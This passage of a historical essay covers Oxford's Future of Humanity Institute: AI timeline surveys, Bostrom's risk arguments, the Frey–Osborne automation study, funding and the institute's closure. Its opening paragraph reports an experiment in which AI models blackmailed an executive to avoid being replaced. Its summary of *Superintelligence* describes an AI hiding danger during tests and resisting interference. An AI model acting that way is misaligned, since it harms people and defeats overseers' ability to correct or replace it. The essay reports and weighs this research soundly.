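In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested a similar situation in an experiment called *Agentic Misalignment*. They put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional firm, where each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models tried to blackmail him, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs. This looks like instrumental convergence, but some models used blackmail even when the replacement would have pursued the same goal, which Bostrom's argument doesn't predict. The models may have been imitating the people and fictional machines in their training data. The researchers had also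 left them few other ways to avoid being replaced, and knew of no such case in ordinary use.

### Asking when it might happen

Bostrom's theses say nothing about dates, and some of his colleagues doubted that experts could supply them. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five well-known claims:

- the hopes of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field
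- the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI
- John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment meant to show that a program could handle Chinese without understanding it
- Ray Kurzweil's forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*
- Omohundro's paper on AI drives.

According to the abstract Armstrong posted online, experts were generally overconfident, models did better than expert judgement, and experts' judgement about AI timelines was poor. Five famous cases can illustrate overconfidence but can't show how common it is.

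In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed AI experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They said they wanted to gauge what people in the field believed, and did not expect well-founded predictions. They asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be.

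| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Average probability of a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 35% |
| Participants in the 2012 AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 19% |
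| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 31% |

The years are medians. The last column combines the answers "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (meaning an existential catastrophe). The overall figure of 31 per cent is the average probability that respondents gave, not the share of respondents who expected a bad outcome. Their median estimate of the chance that superintelligence would follow the first human-level machine was 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within 30 years.

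About two in five replies came from the AGI conferences, whose participants were already committed to building such machines. This matters more for the risk figure than for the dates, because all four groups gave a date between 2040 and 2050 for a 50 per cent chance of such machines, but the two more technical groups thought a bad outcome much less likely. People who found the idea misguided may also have ignored the questionnaire. Dreyfus refused to fill it in and called it "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of those who hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether sceptics had stayed away.

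They also asked which kinds of research would contribute most. Cognitive science came first, with 48 per cent. Artificial neural networks came fourth, with 40 per cent, followed by faster hardware and large datasets. The language models of the 2020s came mainly from combining the last three.

Later surveys have tended to give earlier dates. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave even odds that by 2047 machines would outperform people at every task, a harder test than Müller and Bostrom's. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060, which suggests that these forecasts are still unstable.

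In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group of specialist forecasters, described much faster progress in its scenario "AI 2027", in which AI overtakes the best human AI researchers in 2027. A scenario follows one possible course of events, so it doesn't show how likely that date is. "AI 2027" is also the judgement of a few people, and Armstrong and his colleagues had good reasons to distrust such judgements.

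### How much a small risk matters

In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Bostrom argued that even a tiny reduction in existential risk could be worth more than almost any other good work. If the Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lived for 100 years, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average.

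The sum depends on counting people who may never exist as fully as people alive today, which many philosophers reject. It also multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous benefit. Bostrom had shown how badly that can go wrong in his 2009 paper "Pascal's Mugging", in which an unarmed mugger talks a man out of his wallet by promising him an astronomical reward. In practice, nobody can measure a change of 10⁻⁸ in the risk of extinction either. But if the risk from AI is anywhere near the survey's figures, the argument hardly depends on counting future generations, because people alive today have plenty to lose.

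The "unilateralist's curse", which Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Tom Douglas described, concerns actions that any one of several groups can take and that affect everybody. Examples include publishing a dangerous discovery and altering the climate. Suppose that going ahead would be a mistake, that five groups are able to do it, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it should. Each group has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, so if they decide independently the chance that at least one goes ahead is

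1 − 0.9⁵ = 1 − 0.59 = 0.41

or about 41 per cent. With 20 groups it is 88 per cent, even though no group has become more careless. If all the groups relied on the same evidence they would tend to make the same mistake, and the chance would be closer to 10 per cent.

Bostrom and his co-authors proposed a principle of conformity, under which a group gives weight to other groups' judgement before acting alone. Better still, the groups could set up institutions to coordinate their decisions. The drawback of deferring to others is that the lone dissenter is sometimes right. FHI itself had taken up several subjects that other academics thought ridiculous.

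### *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in 2014, the year after Martin's death. It opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl to help them build their nests. One of them, Scronkfinkle, wants to learn how to tame owls first. The others go off to look for an owl's egg, and Bostrom leaves the story unfinished.

The book argues that people could create superintelligence in several ways, including AI and whole brain emulation. A machine that could improve itself might then pull ahead of all its rivals before anyone could react. Its goal need not be humane (the orthogonality thesis), and it would probably seek more resources and resist interference (instrumental convergence). It would also have a reason to behave well while it was still weak, so tests might not reveal the danger. Bostrom concluded that people should work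 out how to control such a machine, or give it the right goals, before building one, because they might not get a second chance.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology who joined FHI in 2011, made one of the more interesting criticisms in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that many tasks don't need an agent with goals of its own, and that a collection of specialised AI services could provide much of the benefit with less risk. Sandberg thinks this anticipated many later developments. It describes well how people used the first chatbots, but companies have since turned language models into agents that carry out long tasks on their own, which makes Bostrom's question about their goals harder to avoid.

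The book was a New York Times bestseller. Bill Gates, the astronomer Martin Rees and Elon Musk recommended it, and Musk soon became a donor. Parfit reportedly called it a "work of importance". Ough also quotes Sam Altman, then head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, who called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. Altman co-founded OpenAI in December 2015.

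## 2013 to 2026: the jobs study, other donors and the institute's closure

### How the jobs study reached 47 per cent

In September 2013, less than three months after Martin's death, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47 per cent of US jobs were in occupations at high risk of computerisation. Martin had been more willing to make predictions about this subject than any other. Carl Frey worked at the School, and Maike Osborne, who then published as Michael, worked on machine learning in Oxford's engineering department. The Programme and the engineering department hosted the workshop behind the paper, and Bostrom, Sandberg and several of their colleagues commented on it.

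Economists had generally assumed that computers would take over only routine tasks, those a programmer can reduce to explicit rules. Frey and Osborne thought machine learning had removed that limit, because a program with enough data could find patterns that nobody had written down. In 2004 two economists had used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something too complicated to put into rules, but in 2010 Google announced that it had self-driving cars.

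Frey and Osborne expected three human abilities to hold out for another decade or two, and they measured them with nine scores from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the content of jobs:

| Ability that machines lacked | Scores used to measure it |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces |
| Creative intelligence | Originality, knowledge of the fine arts |
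| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, assisting and caring for others |

They had these scores for 702 occupations, which covered about 97 per cent of American employment. With a group of machine learning researchers, they then read the job descriptions of 70 occupations and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the work if enough data were available. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought machines could do all its tasks and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt most sure about, and 37 of the 70 got a 1.

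A program called a Gaussian process classifier learned from these 70 examples how the nine scores related to the labels. It gave every occupation a number f for how automatable it seemed, and converted f into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ)

The probability is 50 per cent when f is 0 and 70 per cent when f is about 0.85. The Gaussian process assumes only that occupations with similar scores should have similar values of f, so a score can matter in some kinds of job and not in others. A simpler model would have assumed that f rises or falls steadily with each score.

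Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation that the experts had labelled automatable and one that they had not, it ranked the first as more automatable about 89 per cent of the time. The simpler model did so 83 per cent of the time. These results show that the experts' labels followed a consistent pattern, but the labels could still be wrong.

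Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability of computerisation was at least 70 per cent. These occupations accounted for 47 per cent of jobs, including most of the work in transport, offices and factories and much of it in sales and services. Another 19 per cent of jobs were at medium risk, and 33 per cent, mostly in management, education, health care, science and the arts, were at low risk. Paralegals were in the high-risk group, though lawyers were at low risk. The risk was generally highest in low-paid jobs that required little education.

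The 47 per cent figure refers to what technology might be able to do over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs would disappear. That would also depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and they did not account for new kinds of work. But they also wrote that high-risk occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", so it was understandable that some readers took the figure for a forecast.

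Many did take it that way, and governments used the method too. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Preparing societies for the future of work* (2026), White House economists combined the scores with wage data and found that 83 per cent of jobs paying under $20 an hour faced pressure from automation, against 4 per cent of those paying over $40. By October 2026 the paper had more than 22,500 citations.

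### Jobs or tasks?

The most influential objection was that machines take over tasks, and few occupations consist only of tasks that machines can do. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) used a survey that asked individual workers what they did, so its estimates of risk could differ between two people with the same job title. Many people in supposedly high-risk occupations spent part of their time on work that is hard to automate, such as dealing with others face to face. The paper therefore estimated that 9 per cent of jobs were automatable, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries.

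Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, replied that this estimate relied on the worker's sex, education and income as well as the work itself. The estimate therefore implied that a female taxi driver with a doctorate was safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven a taxi for decades. This is a good objection, because a self-driving car replaces both drivers equally well. Osborne and Frey also doubted that truck drivers' work varied enough to explain such a large gap, and argued that firms reorganise work to suit new machines. Farm labourers' jobs also varied slightly in 1900, but nearly all of the labourers came to use tractors.

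Frey and Osborne's reply was less convincing about a later OECD study, which left out the personal characteristics and still found only 14 per cent of jobs at high risk. They pointed out that its median job had a 48 per cent chance of automation, but the median job in their own results was also in the medium-risk group, below 70 per cent. The two studies therefore differ less on the typical job than the headline figures suggest. Those figures count only jobs above 70 per cent, and Frey and Osborne's classifier tended to give probabilities close to 0 or 1.

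The hand-labelling is a weaker part of the method than the statistics. In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) noted that the experts had labelled accountants and auditors fully automatable, although the job includes interpreting a firm's records and interviewing its staff. The experts had also assumed that the necessary data would be available, although gathering information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Coelli and Borland then compared the scores with changes in US employment from 2013 to 2018. The scores explained nothing beyond what the older, simpler approach of classifying occupations by whether they were routine and whether they were manual already explained, though five years is a short test of a claim about a decade or two.

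In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Frey and Osborne returned to their estimate in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* and asked whether they had underestimated what machines would soon be able to do. They had rated journalists, scientists and software engineers as low-risk, but language models could now write essays and code. They still expected people to keep the advantage in face-to-face work, radical creativity and manual jobs in messy surroundings. They also suggested that language models might already be close to their limits, which later models soon disproved.

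### Employment since ChatGPT

Ten years after the paper, when the jobs it rated high-risk might have begun to disappear, the American labour market looked fairly normal. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab, writing for Brookings, found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. In December 2025 the investment firm Vanguard told investors that jobs and real wages had grown faster in the roughly 100 occupations most exposed to AI than in the rest of the labour market, as Fortune (2025) reported. Those occupations may have been growing for reasons other than AI.

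The data for 2026 are less reassuring. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), in a version with figures up to the second quarter of 2026, found no statistically significant gap in employment growth since 2023 between the groups of occupations it compared. But *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) found weaker employment growth in occupations where people use AI heavily and much of the work is carrying out tasks rather than judging the results. Randomly shuffling the employment figures among occupations 2,000 times never produced as strong a pattern, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though something other than AI could be responsible.

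These studies measure exposure to recent AI and don't use the 2013 scores, so they are a better test of the fear that the 47 per cent figure caused than of the figure itself. So far they have found no sign of job losses on anything like that scale.

### Who paid for FHI

FHI's own breakdown of its income from 2005 to 2016, which Sandberg gives in a footnote, credits 60 per cent to the School, 20 per cent to the insurer Amlin and 20 per cent to private donors. The main grants were:

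| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The School, first grant | 2006 to 2012 | £1.3 million |
| The School, through the Programme | 2012 to 2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin | 2013 to 2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | About 2015 | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
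| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

The first four rows add up to £4.16 million, of which the School gave 60 per cent, Amlin 22 per cent and private donors 18 per cent. The breakdown is therefore correct for those rows, but it is unclear whether the private total includes the £225,000 that one donor added to the Programme. If it doesn't, the School's share falls to 57 per cent.

The breakdown seems to leave out the grants from the European Research Council and the Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with the risks of AI. Adding both in full, at 2015 exchange rates, would reduce the School's share to about 37 per cent. FHI probably spent much of that money after 2016, which would be a reason to omit it. The European Union's payments for the enhancement project are also missing, although they fell well within the period. "Most of FHI's money" fairly describes the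 School's contribution up to about 2014, but not over the whole period to 2016.

For Martin the sums were small. The School's £2.5 million was about 4 per cent of his original £60 million.

Amlin funded research on a risk that arises because insurers tend to use the same few computer models of hurricanes and earthquakes. One mistake in a model could hurt all of them at once. FHI helped develop a way to score this risk in 2015, then passed the work to another Oxford institute because it was not a natural fit for FHI.

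Open Philanthropy, an American foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave FHI much more freedom. In 2018 it granted FHI £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the Faculty of Philosophy's history. This grant alone was more than five times what the School had given in total. FHI grew to about 40 staff. It expanded its work on AI governance (the rules and institutions needed to manage AI), set up a team on biological risks, and started a two-year programme for young researchers. It left a large part of the grant unspent because by then it was having trouble hiring.

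### The hiring freeze and the closure

The School had paid for FHI, but FHI was based in the Faculty of Philosophy and stayed there after the School's grants ended. New donors could cover salaries, but FHI still had to hire people and accept grants through the Faculty, under Oxford's rules and pay scales. This arrangement worked better when FHI had three or four researchers than when it had 40. By the end of the 2010s FHI was larger than the Faculty, and most of FHI's staff were not philosophers.

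Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". After the donor and the university had both approved one small grant, getting the money into FHI's account took reading and writing 308 emails. Staff called that amount of work "the Oxford" and made it a unit. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to make senior appointments from other disciplines. In 2020 the Faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. It occasionally allowed exceptions, but FHI could no longer replace most of the people who left.

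The freeze also made it harder for FHI to keep its staff. The AI governance group, by then its largest team, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Jan Kulveit, who ran a project forecasting the spread of COVID-19, had an offer of funding to extend it worldwide. He told Ough that the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. By mid-2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size.

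To resolve the institute's difficulties, FHI's senior staff considered moving to the Faculty of Physics, joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university, and hiring a chief executive to manage the institute while Bostrom directed the research. None of these plans succeeded. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy announced that it would not renew the remaining staff contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

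The university has said very little about the closure. It said in a statement that it would "regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided after such a review to close FHI. It also recognised FHI's contribution to the field. Ough sent it detailed questions and received the same statement. Bostrom told him that the university's stated reason was that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI.

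FHI's account is far more detailed, but it gives only one side of the dispute. Ough relied mostly on former staff, the Faculty's chair declined to speak to him, and the magazine that published his article receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor. The criticism of FHI is easier to trust because much of it comes from those former staff.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed FHI and the Programme before helping to found a similar centre at Cambridge, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Some of the staff's offences were trivial, such as using Gmail instead of the university's email, travelling without risk assessments, and once leaving the Faculty to pay the monthly bill for a guest's SIM card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership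 but criticised his management. He thought Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg also concedes that FHI neglected university politics and kept its informal structure for too long.

The Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford group working on large questions about the future, belonged to the same Faculty and outlived FHI. Its work was more conventional, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the Faculty's rules alone did not make FHI's closure inevitable. At a wake in an Oxford pub, Ord told colleagues that the closure had been "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause. The evidence supports him, since FHI had done little to cultivate the goodwill of the institution it depended on, and that institution had the power to stop it hiring.

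### Bostrom's email and the criticism of longtermism

In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, when he was 23, because he had learned that a critic was about to release it. In the email he wrote that he thought Black people were less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur while describing how others would hear the remark. In his 2023 apology he called the email "disgusting" and repudiated it. But he also wrote that whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups was outside his expertise, and some of his staff found the apology insensitive.

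The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it thought his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university also told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him. The email can't explain the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public. But it damaged FHI's reputation and left the institute without its director for months when it was already in trouble.

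Émile Torres, the critic who found the email, had once supported longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Torres and others took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind the movement. The Observer also discussed the email and longtermism in its report on FHI.

Such critics could point to FHI's own history, since human enhancement was one of its founding subjects and Bostrom had long been a prominent transhumanist. Still, an email from 1996 can't show whether longtermism is true. Many people who want to prevent pandemics or nuclear war have no interest in enhancement, and their reasons don't depend on Bostrom's character. A better objection is that calculations like Bostrom's about future lives can make almost any harm to living people look small.

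### AI research at the School in 2025 and 2026

The School's work on AI continued after the Programme and FHI ended. In January 2015 it set up a separate programme on technology and employment, with support from the bank Citi, to continue the jobs research. Frey directs the programme, which is now called the Oxford Martin Programme on the Future of Work. The School reports that the programme's directors gave evidence in 2026 to a House of Commons inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce.

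The School also has an AI Governance Initiative, which is closer to FHI's old concerns. Ord, one of the first researchers Bostrom chose for FHI, has moved there.
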